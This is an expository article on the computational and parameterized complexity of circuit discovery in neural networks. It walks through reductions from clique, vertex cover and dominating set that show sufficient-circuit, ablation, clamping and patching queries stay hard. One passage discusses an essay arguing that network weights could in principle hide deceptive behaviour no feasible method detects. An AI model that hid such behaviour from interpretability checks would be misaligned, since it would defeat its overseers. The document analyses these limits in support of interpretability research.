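# Parameterized Complexity of Circuit Discovery: Which Bounds Make the Search Tractable

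## Circuit queries and what it means to fix a parameter

Circuit discovery is the search for a small part of a neural network that accounts for something the whole network does. It belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Much of the work relies on the circuit hypothesis, the idea that a network may carry out a given capability through a small subnetwork, with most of its neurons irrelevant to the task. Where this is true, someone who finds the subnetwork can describe the behaviour briefly and change it by intervening on a few neurons. Researchers hope to use circuits to check systems for safety, locate vulnerabilities and prune networks so that they need less compute.

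Much of the search for circuits is manual, and the automated methods are heuristics, which come with no guarantee and often disagree about the circuit behind a task. Computational complexity theory, the study of how the time to solve a problem grows with the size of its input, can help determine whether a better general method can exist. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) carried out the first systematic analysis of this kind in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They precisely defined the questions that circuit researchers ask, called them circuit queries, and proved many of them NP-hard, which means that no algorithm answers them quickly for every network unless a widely believed conjecture is false. The practical question is whether the search becomes feasible when some quantity is small, such as the number of layers or the size of the circuit.

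There was little earlier work on circuit queries. Ramaswamy in 2019, and Adolfi and van Rooij in 2023, examined a few on abstract biological networks, which they modelled as general graphs. Adolfi and colleagues consider those results too far from artificial networks to guide circuit discovery in them. Subercaseaux named the complexity of circuit queries as an open problem in 2020. That same year, Barceló, Subercaseaux and others published results on a related topic, how hard it is to explain a network's decision in terms of its input features. The 2025 paper grew out of Adolfi's doctoral dissertation and addressed the open problem for a standard type of artificial network.

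### Networks, circuits and sufficiency

The network here is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which arranges its neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and its own constant (the bias), and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Layer i computes hᵢ = max(0, hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ), where Wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ holds the biases and h₀ = x is the input. The last layer applies a step function instead of ReLU, so every output is 0 or 1.

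A circuit is a subset of the neurons together with the connections among them. Leaving a neuron out has the same effect as setting its output to zero, which is called zero-ablation. The input and output neurons always stay, since otherwise the circuit couldn't be compared with the full network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit more loosely, as any subgraph of the network's computation graph, and the analyst decides whether a node stands for a neuron, an attention head or a convolution filter. Adolfi and colleagues always use single neurons as the units. They chose MLPs partly because transformers, the architecture behind large language models, contain them, so a hardness result for neurons in an MLP is also relevant to neuron-level searches in a transformer.

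Consider a network with one input neuron, three hidden neurons A, B and C, and one output neuron. The input x is 0 or 1. A and B each copy the input, while C computes 1 − x. The output neuron adds the three values, subtracts ½, and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 if it is negative. The result is 1 + 1 + 0 − ½ = 1½ for x = 1 and 0 + 0 + 1 − ½ = ½ for x = 0, so the network outputs 1 either way.

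Consider a circuit with only three neurons, the input, A and the output. For x = 1, it computes 1 − ½ = ½ and outputs 1, as the full network does. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit with this property sufficient. But for x = 0, it computes −½ and outputs 0, which is wrong. A circuit that matches the network on both inputs needs C and either A or B, so it has at least four neurons.

A local query concerns a single input or a finite list of inputs, and a global query concerns every possible input. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit of itself, so a query that accepted any sufficient circuit would be uninformative, and queries usually bound the circuit's size. In the local bounded sufficient-circuit query, we are given an MLP M, an input x and a whole number u, and must find a circuit C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or report that none exists. The global form drops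 x from the input and requires C(x) = M(x) for all x. In the small network above, with u = 3, the local query for x = 1 has two answers, since either A or B would work, and the global query has none. With u = 4, both queries have answers.

A researcher may also want a minimum circuit, the smallest sufficient circuit in the network, which turns the query into an optimisation problem. The researcher may instead settle for a minimal circuit, a sufficient circuit in which no smaller subset of the neurons is also sufficient. Even then, a much smaller sufficient circuit may exist elsewhere in the same network.

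### Why the search is hard

Computer scientists count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning it takes at most about nᶜ steps on an input of size n, for some constant c. For a circuit query, n is essentially the length of the network's description, including all its weights and biases. Running an MLP on one input takes polynomial time, so a proposed circuit for the local query can be checked quickly by running the circuit and the network on x and comparing the outputs.

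NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Being able to check the evidence quickly does not mean a computer can find it quickly. A network with 300 removable neurons contains 2³⁰⁰ circuits, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, would then equal NP. Almost nobody expects that, although the question remains open. The bounded local query is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP.

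Global queries belong to a class called Sigma-2 (Σ₂ᵖ), which contains questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, the outputs agree?". Even a proposed circuit is hard to check, because the outputs could disagree on just one of the 2ᵐ possible inputs, where m is the number of binary input neurons.

All of this concerns the worst case. NP-hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast and correct on every network, but an algorithm could still do well on the networks people actually train. Adolfi and colleagues defend the worst-case approach by arguing that too little is known about the structure of interpretability problems to justify more favorable assumptions. If trained networks do have some property that makes the problem easier, a theorem has to state it explicitly, and parameters serve that purpose.

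### From one measure of size to two

A parameter, written k, is a quantity of the problem that the analysis tracks separately from the total size n. The textbook *Parameterized Algorithms* introduces the idea with two problems about graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some pairs.

Vertex cover is the problem of choosing at most k points so that every edge has at least one chosen end. The problem is NP-hard, but a simple method handles small k. The method picks any edge with neither end chosen. One of its two ends has to go into the cover, so the method tries each in turn and continues with the edges that remain. Each choice adds one of at most k points to the cover, so the tree of choices has at most 2ᵏ branches. The work on each branch is roughly proportional to n, the number of points, so the total is about 2ᵏ · n steps, with a further factor of k for inspecting the edges.

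Clique is the problem of finding k points in a graph with an edge between every two of them. Brute force checks every set of k points, and a graph with n points has on the order of nᵏ such sets.

Let n = 10,000 and k = 10. Vertex cover then takes 2¹⁰ · 10,000, or about ten million, steps. The extra factor of ten raises this to a hundred million, which a computer running a billion steps a second finishes in about a tenth of a second. For clique, nᵏ is 10⁴⁰. Counting each set of ten points only once reduces this to about 2.7 × 10³³ sets, but checking a billion sets a second would still take about 90 million billion years. Doubling n doubles the work for vertex cover and multiplies the work for clique by about a thousand.

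For any fixed k both methods run in polynomial time, so classical complexity theory does not distinguish them, but parameterized complexity does. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) with respect to k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where f may grow arbitrarily fast but c does not depend on k. It is in the larger class XP if some algorithm solves it in time n raised to the power f(k), so the exponent may grow with k. Vertex cover is FPT. The enumeration method puts clique in XP, and it also puts the bounded local circuit query in XP with respect to the circuit size u, because one can run every subset of at most u neurons on the given input. In a network of 10,000 neurons, this is already infeasible at u = 10, by the calculation above.

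Membership in FPT doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm either. At k = 60, the vertex-cover method needs about 10²² steps on a graph of 10,000 points, and f can grow much faster than 2ᵏ. Membership means that the faster-than-polynomial part of the running time depends only on the parameter. Whether the parameter is small enough in practice has to be measured.

### Evidence that a parameter does not help

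Fast matrix multiplication solves clique faster than enumeration does. Its running time is about n raised to the power ωk/3 when k is divisible by 3, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) puts ω at 9/4 or less. For n = 10,000 and k = 9, this means 10²⁷ steps instead of the 10³⁶ that enumeration needs, but k is still in the exponent. Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, notes that an algorithm from November 2026 lowers the exponent again, that the exponent remains proportional to k, and that nobody knows whether it could grow more slowly.

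NP-hardness cannot explain why clique appears to have no FPT algorithm. If clique were NP-hard at k = 100, then P would equal NP, because enumeration solves that case in polynomial time. Theorists therefore use a separate assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* states it concretely as the claim that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time f(k) · nᶜ, for any computable f and constant c. The assumption has a role in parameterized complexity like that of P ≠ NP in classical complexity. It has not been refuted, although the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, was refuted in October 2026.

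A problem is W[1]-hard if there is a parameterized reduction from clique to it. Such a reduction must preserve the answer, run in time f(k) · nᶜ, and keep the new parameter below some function of the old one. The last condition is needed to show that a problem stays hard when the parameter is small. If a construction turned cliques in a graph into circuits in a network, but the network's depth grew with the number of points in the graph, it might prove the circuit query NP-hard but would leave open whether the query is easy for shallow networks. A reduction that rules this out must keep the network shallow however large the graph becomes, as the reduction from clique that Adolfi and colleagues use does. W[1] is followed by a sequence of classes, W[2] and so on, for problems that appear harder still. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), which applies the same theory to combinations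 of models, places the whole sequence inside XP.

Some problems are NP-hard even when the parameter is fixed at a certain constant, and these are called para-NP-hard. One example is vertex colouring, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into k groups with no edge inside any group. It is NP-hard already at k = 3. An algorithm with running time n to the power f(k) would solve that case in polynomial time and prove P = NP, so vertex colouring is very probably in neither XP nor FPT. For circuit discovery, para-NP-hard is the most discouraging classification a parameter can receive. A search with a W[1]-hard parameter may still be feasible when the parameter is two or three, but a para-NP-hard parameter can leave the search NP-hard even at a small constant value.

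A problem that is hard for one parameter may be tractable for another. Clique is W[1]-hard with respect to k but FPT with respect to the maximum degree Δ. Every clique containing a given vertex consists of that vertex and some of its neighbours, so an algorithm need only check the at most 2^Δ subsets of each neighbourhood. *Parameterized Algorithms* gives the running time as 2^Δ · Δ² · n. With Δ = 20 and n = 10,000, this is about 4 × 10¹² steps, which would take a little over an hour at a billion steps a second.

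### The parameters of a circuit query

Adolfi and colleagues measure seven quantities in both the given network and the requested circuit. The table gives their values for the five-neuron network described earlier and for its three-neuron circuit of the input, A and the output. Depth includes the input and output layers, and weights and biases are measured by absolute value.

| Quantity | Symbol for the network | Value in the example | Symbol for the circuit | Value in the example |
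|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (number of layers) | L | 3 | l | 3 |
| Width (neurons in the widest layer) | L_w | 3 | l_w | 1 |
| Total neurons | U | 5 | u | 3 |
| Input neurons | U_I | 1 | u_I | 1 |
| Output neurons | U_O | 1 | u_O | 1 |
| Largest weight | W | 1 | w | 1 |
| Largest bias | B | 1 | b | ½ |

A theorem may treat several of these as parameters at once. A query is FPT with respect to a set of parameters if an algorithm solves it in time f · nᶜ, where f may depend on every parameter in the set.

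A problem that is tractable for one set of parameters is also tractable for every set that contains those parameters. For example, an algorithm that is fast whenever the depth and width are small is also fast when the depth, width and largest weight are small, because f need not depend on the weight.

If a query is hard for a set of parameters, it is also hard for every subset of them. For example, if a query is W[1]-hard when parameterized by both depth and circuit size, it has no FPT algorithm for depth alone unless FPT = W[1], because such an algorithm would also be FPT for the pair.

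Adolfi and colleagues prove that the bounded sufficient-circuit query, both local and global, is W[1]-hard with twelve of the fourteen quantities as parameters at the same time. By the second rule, this hardness holds for all 4,095 non-empty combinations of the twelve, so none of them is enough to make the query FPT. The other two quantities are the given network's width and its total number of neurons, U. The query is FPT when U is the parameter, because an algorithm can test all 2^U subsets of neurons. Since U is at most depth times width, the query is also FPT when depth and width are both parameters. Neither inheritance rule settles the case of width alone, because tractability with both parameters does not imply tractability with one, and the hardness proof does not keep width small.

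## Network depth and circuit size: why small values do not remove the hardness

Adolfi and colleagues use a single construction to prove that twelve of the fourteen quantities do not make the sufficient-circuit query tractable. They translate any graph into a four-layer network that has a small sufficient circuit exactly when the graph has a clique. A fast method for finding small circuits in shallow networks would therefore also find cliques quickly, and no fast method for finding cliques is known.

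### From a graph to a network

The translation starts with a graph and a clique size k. A clique of k vertices (points) has s = k(k − 1)/2 edges. The network built from the graph has these layers:

1. One input neuron, which receives the value 1.
2. One neuron for each vertex, with bias 0 and a weight of 1 from the input neuron.
3. One neuron for each edge, with bias −1. It has a weight of 1 from the two vertex neurons at the ends of the edge and a weight of 0 from all the others.
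4. One output neuron, with bias −(s − 1) and a weight of 1 from every edge neuron.

The circuit query for this network is whether some circuit of at most s + k + 2 neurons, where s = k(k − 1)/2, gives the same output as the whole network on the input 1. This budget covers k vertex neurons, the s edge neurons between them, the input and the output.

On input 1, every vertex neuron in the circuit outputs 1. An edge neuron acts as an AND gate. If both of its vertex neurons are in the circuit, it computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If one is missing, it computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if both are missing, the ReLU turns −1 into 0. The output neuron counts the active edge neurons and subtracts s − 1, so the result is positive only when at least s are active.

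Graphs with fewer than s edges need separate treatment because the whole network then outputs 0, and the input and output neurons alone would match it. Such a graph cannot contain a clique of size k, so the translation can count the edges first and, if there are fewer than s, return a fixed network known to have no circuit within its budget.

### A graph with four vertices

A small example with k = 3 is the graph with vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 and edges 12, 13, 23 and 34. It has one triangle, and vertex 4 is joined only to vertex 3. The network has 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 neurons, and its output neuron has bias −2. On input 1, all four edge neurons are active, the output neuron computes 4 − 2 = 2, and the network outputs 1. The budget is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons.

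A sufficient circuit needs at least three active edge neurons, and there are four ways to choose three of the four edges.

| Edge neurons kept | Vertex neurons they need | Size of the circuit | Within the budget of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13, 23 | 1, 2, 3 | 8 | Yes |
| 12, 13, 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | No |
| 12, 23, 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | No |
| 13, 23, 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | No |

Only the triangle fits within the size bound. Removing vertex neuron 4 from the circuit in the second row would reduce it to eight neurons, but edge neuron 34 would then output 0. The output neuron would compute 2 − 2 = 0, and the circuit would output 0 instead of 1.

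That last step depends on the output neuron's value when its sum is exactly zero. The construction needs the step function used in the proofs, which returns 1 only for positive sums. In the published definition of the network, the step function also returns 1 at zero. Under that definition, edges 12 and 13 with vertices 1, 2 and 3 would form a sufficient circuit of seven neurons, although they are not a triangle. Changing the output bias to −(s − ½) would make the construction work with either step function, because the sum could then never be zero.

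In this example, a simple search can also miss the smallest circuit. Suppose an algorithm starts with all ten neurons and removes them one at a time, as long as the output stays at 1. If it removes edge neuron 23 first, it stops at the nine-neuron circuit in the second row. That circuit is minimal, because every further removal changes the output, but it isn't a minimum circuit. If the algorithm removes vertex neuron 4 first, it can then remove edge neuron 34 and reach the triangle, which is smaller.

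### Why a circuit within the budget must be a clique

If the graph has a clique of size k, the clique's k vertex neurons and s edge neurons, together with the input and the output, form a sufficient circuit. All s edge neurons are active, so the output neuron computes s − (s − 1) = 1, and the circuit uses exactly the budget.

Conversely, any sufficient circuit within the budget gives a clique of size k. The circuit outputs 1, so it has at least s active edge neurons, and each of these needs both of its vertex neurons. Since m vertices have at most m(m − 1)/2 edges between them, fewer than k vertices cannot have s edges, so the circuit has at least k vertex neurons. Together with s edge neurons, the input and the output, k vertex neurons use up the budget, so the circuit has exactly k vertex neurons and s edge neurons. Since k vertices have s edges only if every two of them are joined, the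 vertices form a clique.

A computer can build the network in polynomial time, and clique is NP-hard, so the bounded local query is NP-hard as well.

### Which quantities the construction keeps small

The same network settles the parameterized question. The table gives the fourteen quantities for k of at least 3.

| Quantity | In the network | In the requested circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4 | 4 |
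| Input neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Output neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias | s − 1 | s − 1 |
| Width | Number of vertices or of edges, whichever is larger | s |
| Total neurons | Vertices + edges + 2 | s + k + 2 |

Only two entries, the network's width and its total number of neurons, depend on the size of the graph. The other twelve are constants or depend on k alone. For a graph with 1,000 vertices and 20,000 edges and k = 10, the network has 21,002 neurons and a width of 20,000. The requested circuit has 57 neurons and a width of 45, and the largest bias is 44. The circuit's size and width and the largest bias stay the same for a graph with a million vertices and the same k.

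The translation therefore meets the conditions for a parameterized reduction from clique, which makes the query W[1]-hard for all twelve quantities together.

### Depth, weights and biases

The construction has depth 4 for every k, so for depth alone it proves more than W[1]-hardness. An algorithm that ran in polynomial time on all four-layer networks would solve clique in polynomial time for every k, and P would equal NP. The problem is therefore para-NP-hard when parameterized by depth. Adolfi and colleagues call it counterintuitive that shallow networks do not make the query easier.

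The numbers of input and output neurons and the largest weight are also constant in the construction, so limiting them as well as depth doesn't remove the hardness. The largest bias grows with k, but dividing the output neuron's bias and all its incoming weights by s − 1 prevents this. The division preserves the sign of the neuron's sum, so the network's output stays the same. The output bias is now −1, and no weight or bias in the network exceeds 1. The query therefore remains NP-hard even when the network has four layers, one input, one output, and weights and biases of at most 1. However, the weights into the output neuron are now fractions, such as 1/44 for k = 10, that need more digits as k grows.

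In a three-layer network with a single output neuron, the local query is easy. The input neurons always stay in the circuit, so each hidden neuron's value on the given input does not depend on which other hidden neurons are kept, and each kept neuron adds a fixed amount to the output neuron's sum. If the network outputs 1, an algorithm can sort the hidden neurons by this amount and add the largest contributions until the sum is positive. If the network outputs 0, it starts from the most negative contributions instead. In both cases it finds a smallest circuit in polynomial time.

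With many output neurons, three layers are enough for NP-hardness. Take a graph and build a network with one input, one hidden neuron for each vertex and one output neuron for each edge. Each output neuron has bias 0 and is connected with weight 1 to the hidden neurons for the two ends of its edge. On input 1, every output of the full network is 1. A circuit gives the same outputs only if it keeps the hidden neuron for at least one end of every edge, so a smallest sufficient circuit corresponds to a smallest vertex cover. With one output neuron, the problem is easy at three layers and hard at four, and real networks of interest usually have more than four.

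Depth does affect the difficulty of some related problems. Barceló and others, in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), studied how hard it is to explain an MLP's decisions in terms of its input. The W classes of parameterized complexity distinguished shallow networks from deep ones, which the classical complexity classes did not.

### Circuit size

Circuit size fails less severely as a parameter, because the local query is W[1]-hard when parameterized by it but still in XP. We can estimate how far enumeration gets in a network with 10,000 hidden neurons by assuming, generously, that a computer tests a billion circuits a second.

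| Hidden neurons in the circuit | Number of circuits to test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | Under 3 minutes |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | About 5 days |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | About 26 years |
| 8 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | About 80 billion years |

An exhaustive search is realistic for circuits of three or four neurons. Searching exhaustively for larger circuits requires another restriction, such as a short list of candidate neurons.

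W[1]-hardness rules out a constant exponent, but it does not imply that enumeration is the fastest method. In the clique networks, a circuit for k = 10 has 55 hidden neurons, so plain enumeration takes about n⁵⁵ steps. An algorithm that chooses only the ten vertex neurons and then adds every edge neuron between them takes about n¹⁰ steps, which is still out of reach for a network of 10,000 neurons.

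A researcher might also accept a circuit close to the smallest in size, and in the clique networks a rough approximation is easy to find. Removing neurons one at a time always ends with exactly s edge neurons and at most 2s vertex neurons, so the resulting circuit is less than three times as large as the smallest. For k = 10, it has at most 137 neurons, compared with 57 for a circuit built from a clique.

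Adolfi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, the smallest sufficient circuit has no polynomial-time approximation scheme, a family of polynomial-time algorithms that come within any chosen percentage of the optimum. Their proof reduces vertex cover to this problem, and the three-layer network above illustrates the idea. If every vertex has at most three edges, a cover needs at least a third as many vertices as the graph has edges. The hidden neurons then make up a substantial share of the smallest circuit, so a circuit within 1 per cent of the smallest gives a vertex cover within about 4 per cent of the smallest. An approximation scheme for vertex cover on graphs with a bounded number of edges per vertex would imply P = NP.

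### Global queries

The clique network shows that the global query is also hard. It has one input neuron, so the only binary inputs are 0 and 1. On input 0, every vertex and edge neuron outputs 0 and the output neuron's sum is negative, so the network outputs 0, as does every circuit in it. A circuit that is correct on input 1 is therefore correct on both inputs, so the global query has the same answer as the local one. All twelve quantities keep their values, so the global query is W[1]-hard for the same set of parameters.

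The proof works even if the network's output does not depend on its input. Setting the weights from the input neuron to 0 and the biases of the vertex neurons to 1 makes the vertex neurons output 1 for any input, including real numbers, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The hardness here comes from the choice among exponentially many subsets of neurons. A global query over many inputs has a second source of difficulty, which makes it Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

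### Counting circuits

A heuristic may find a good circuit by luck when there are many of them, even if finding the smallest circuit is hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues therefore asked whether an algorithm could count the sufficient circuits in a network, to estimate how likely a search is to succeed.

In the clique networks, cliques of size k correspond one-to-one with sufficient circuits within the budget, so an algorithm that counted these circuits would also count the cliques. The example above has one triangle and one circuit of at most eight neurons. Adding an edge between vertices 2 and 4 creates a second triangle, 234. The network grows to eleven neurons and the budget stays at eight, but two circuits now fit within the budget.

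The class #P contains the problems of counting the pieces of evidence for a yes answer to a problem in NP. A fast algorithm for one of the hardest problems in #P would also give fast algorithms for every problem in NP and in Σ₂ᵖ. Counting the local sufficient circuits of bounded size is #P-complete, and counting the global ones is #P-hard. Both problems are also #W[1]-hard, the counting equivalent of W[1]-hard, for the same twelve parameters. An FPT algorithm for counting circuits would also decide whether any circuit exists, because it would show whether the count is zero.

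Counting minimal sufficient circuits can be hard even when finding one is easy. In the three-layer network built from vertex cover, removing hidden neurons one at a time quickly produces such a circuit. The network has as many of these circuits as the graph has minimal vertex covers, and counting those covers is #P-complete. Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting minimal sufficient circuits without a size limit is #P-complete, but how hard it is to find one in an arbitrary network remains open.

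This growth limits circuit counting even in very small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained MLPs with two inputs and two hidden layers of equal width to compute logic gates such as XOR, then tried to count the circuits that reproduce a gate perfectly. The number of candidates grew so quickly that the paper tested only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the network's components.

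### What the proof implies for trained networks

The networks in these proofs were not trained. Their weights encode a graph, and their output neuron only counts. When the abstract of Adolfi and colleagues appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected, after what they called a very brief skim, that the problems were defined so broadly that some cases were bound to be very hard.

Dmitry Vaintrob makes a similar argument at more length in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, which is about detecting deceptive behaviour rather than circuit discovery. Vaintrob accepts that a network's weights could in principle hide behaviour that no feasible method would detect, but treats whether training produces such weights as a separate question. The comparison is with software, where no method can prove the properties of arbitrary programs, yet engineers have formally verified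 versions of the Linux kernel. Vaintrob offers this as a plausible story rather than a prediction, and also doubts that a complete neuron-level understanding of networks is likely or desirable.

The objection is correct that the theorem does not settle how hard circuit discovery is in trained networks. The complaint about breadth is weaker, because Adolfi and colleagues narrowed the problem in twelve ways at once and it stayed hard. If circuit discovery is easier in trained networks, shallow depth, small circuits and modest weights cannot be the only reasons, because the clique networks have all these properties too.

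In their reply, Adolfi and colleagues grant that trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, but they believe the evidence so far points the other way. They cite experiments in which heuristics found circuits that were unfaithful to the network or larger than necessary, and they suggest worst-case analysis gives a lower bound on the difficulty of real cases. This evidence is fairly weak. A poor heuristic can fail on an easy problem, and a worst-case theorem by itself gives no lower bound for any particular class of trained networks. Their stronger argument is that even if helpful structure exists, someone has to identify it before an algorithm can use it and come with a guarantee.

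There is also evidence that exact answers can sometimes be computed. The local query is NP-complete, so one can translate it into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but solvers for it often work well in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* reports experiments with a related approach on small trained vision networks. The approach uses blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network's behaviour. It requires a criterion that a good circuit still meets after components are added, so every good circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set.

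The size of the smallest selection that includes a component from every known blocking set is therefore a lower bound on the size of any good circuit. Finding that selection is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete, but modern solvers often handle it efficiently. The experimenters searched for blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, removing components one at a time produced a circuit exactly as large as this lower bound, which proves that no smaller good circuit existed. Unlike in the local query, a circuit had to stay close to the network's output over a region of inputs and under a range of values for the removed components.

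The clique networks satisfy the same requirement, because adding neurons can only raise the output neuron's sum. But their hidden neurons contain no small blocking sets. In the network with 1,000 vertex neurons and 20,000 edge neurons, removing any three hidden neurons leaves at least 17,003 edge neurons active, and the output needs only 45. A search for blocking sets of up to three neurons would find none, so it would give no useful lower bound.

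This difference suggests another parameter. Suppose that adding neurons never breaks a circuit, and that every blocking set contains a blocking set of at most d neurons. An algorithm can then find a small circuit as the vertex-cover method does. It starts with only the neurons that must stay. While the circuit is not sufficient, the neurons outside it form a blocking set, which the algorithm shrinks to at most d neurons by dropping those not needed for blocking. Any sufficient circuit must contain at least one of the remaining neurons, so the algorithm tries adding each in turn. With at most u additions, it explores at most dᵘ branches, which makes the local query FPT for d and u together. For d = 3 and u = 16, that is about 43 million branches. The vision experiments do not establish that d is small, because they looked only for small blocking sets and did not rule out large ones that contain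 no smaller one.

Adolfi and colleagues mention redundancy as a kind of structure that might help. If many circuits in a network produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives evidence of redundancy in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 124 million parameters. The discovery method DiscoGP repeatedly found sparse circuits for the same tasks when started from different random seeds. Even in the worst runs, the circuits were at least 82 per cent accurate and used at most 4.3 per cent of the model's connections. This level of accuracy is a looser standard than exact agreement with the model.

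Redundancy doesn't necessarily make the smallest circuit easier to find. The clique networks are highly redundant, since any 45 edge neurons and their vertex neurons reproduce the output when k = 10, but finding a circuit of 57 neurons is still as hard as finding a clique. Redundancy also makes a circuit less useful as an explanation. If several circuits reproduce the same behaviour, each is a competing account of how the network produces it, and sufficiency is not enough to choose between them.

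## Ablation, patching and robustness: hard in general, feasible inside a small region

A sufficient circuit has to work alone, with everything else in the network set to zero. Many interpretability experiments instead keep the rest of the network running, change a few neurons and check whether the output changes. Adolfi and colleagues define several such queries and prove that all are hard in general, even when the network is shallow and only a few neurons may change. One of them, robustness, becomes fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) when the search covers only a small region of the network. The same algorithm answers some of the other queries inside that region.

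### The queries

The table states each query for a single input x, with a limit k on the number of neurons.

| Query | Task |
|---|---|
| Ablation | Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the network's output |
| Clamping | Find at most k neurons such that fixing them all at a given value r changes the output |
| Patching | Find at most k hidden neurons such that giving them the values they take on another input y makes the output on x equal the output on y |
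| Necessary circuit | Find at most k neurons that include at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit |
| Robustness | Decide whether the output stays the same after every possible removal of at most k neurons from a given region H |

A few restrictions rule out trivial answers. Output neurons cannot be ablated or clamped, and ablation must leave at least one path from an input to an output. Every circuit includes the input and output neurons, so a necessary circuit is informative only if it consists of hidden neurons, as the hardness proof assumes.

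In the five-neuron network described earlier, hidden neurons A and B copy the input, C computes 1 − x, and the output neuron outputs 1 if the three values sum to more than ½. For x = 1, removing either A or B leaves the output at 1 because the other still contributes 1. Removing both changes the output to 0, so {A, B} is the smallest ablation set. It is also the smallest necessary circuit, since every sufficient circuit for this input contains A or B. If the region H is {A, B}, the network is robust to removing one neuron from H but not both.

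In the global versions of ablation, clamping and patching, a single set of neurons must work for every input x. A global necessary circuit must share at least one neuron with every circuit that is sufficient on all inputs, and global robustness requires that no permitted removal changes the output on any input.

The local versions of ablation, clamping and patching are NP-complete. They are in NP because running the modified network once is enough to check a proposed set. Checking every set of at most k neurons this way puts them in XP with respect to k. The hardness proofs show that they are very unlikely to be FPT.

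### Ablation and clamping

The clique network from the previous section outputs 1 as long as enough edge neurons are active. Removing neurons can only switch it off, and the removed neurons need not form a clique. For ablation, Adolfi and colleagues instead build a network that outputs 0 and switches to 1 when the right k neurons are removed.

Each vertex of the graph has a supporting neuron and an inhibiting neuron, which both output 1. A third neuron, the regulator, receives the supporting neuron's output with weight 1 and the inhibiting neuron's with weight −2. Its sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so it outputs 0. Removing the inhibiting neuron raises the sum to 1 and switches the regulator on. The rest of the network is as before, with the regulators in place of the vertex neurons. Each edge neuron is active only if both of its regulators are, and the output neuron is active only if at least s = k(k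 − 1)/2 edge neurons are. Removing a neuron that isn't an inhibiting neuron cannot raise the output neuron's sum, so k removals change the output only if they switch on the k regulators of a clique.

For the earlier graph with edges 12, 13, 23 and 34 and k = 3, this network has 18 neurons and an output bias of −2. Removing the inhibiting neurons of vertices 1, 2 and 3 activates three edge neurons, so the output is 3 − 2 = 1. Removing those of vertices 1, 3 and 4 activates only the edge neurons for 13 and 34, so the output stays at 2 − 2 = 0. The input neuron has a bias of 1 and its value does not depend on the input, so the proof also covers the global query.

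Clamping can switch neurons on directly, so its construction needs no inhibition and only one hidden layer. The vertex neurons are the inputs, all at 0, and the clamping value is 1. Clamping the k vertex neurons of a clique activates its s edge neurons and changes the output. For k = 3, clamping three edge neurons instead also reaches s = 3, even if the graph has no triangle. For k ≥ 4, no set of k neurons that includes an edge neuron is enough to change the output, and clique remains hard when restricted to these values of k.

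### Patching

The proof for patching starts from dominating set, the problem of choosing k vertices so that every other vertex has an edge to a chosen one. This problem is W[2]-hard with respect to k, so it appears harder than clique.

In the network, each vertex has an input neuron and a hidden neuron that copies it. Each vertex also has an AND neuron, which outputs 1 only if the copies for that vertex and all its neighbours output 1, and a NOT neuron that reverses the result. The output neuron outputs 1 only if every NOT neuron does. The all-ones input x gives the output 0, and the all-zeros input y gives the output 1.

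Patching a hidden copy with its value from y sets it to 0. This switches off the AND neurons for that vertex and its neighbours, which switches on their NOT neurons. The output on x becomes 1 once the patched vertices dominate the graph. Directly patching an AND or NOT neuron covers only one vertex, so it never does better than patching that vertex's copy.

### What the proofs bound

The table gives the values in each construction, using absolute values for weights and biases. The last column is for the proof about necessary circuits, which reduces from hitting set.

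| Quantity | Ablation | Clamping | Patching | Necessary circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source problem | Clique | Clique | Dominating set | Hitting set |
| Layers | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Input neurons | 1 | Number of vertices | Number of vertices | 1 |
| Output neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias | s − 1 | s − 1 | Number of vertices − 1 | Size of the largest set − 1 |
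| Neurons to find | k | k | k | k |

None of the proofs bounds the network's width or its total number of neurons. All of these queries are FPT with respect to the total number of neurons, and so also with respect to depth and width together.

The published proofs for clamping and patching do not bound the number of input neurons either, so they leave open whether these queries are easier with few inputs. Small changes to the networks in those proofs show that they are not. For clamping, one can make the vertex neurons a hidden layer and connect a single input neuron to them with weight 0. For patching, a single input neuron can feed all the hidden copies, with x = 1 and y = 0.

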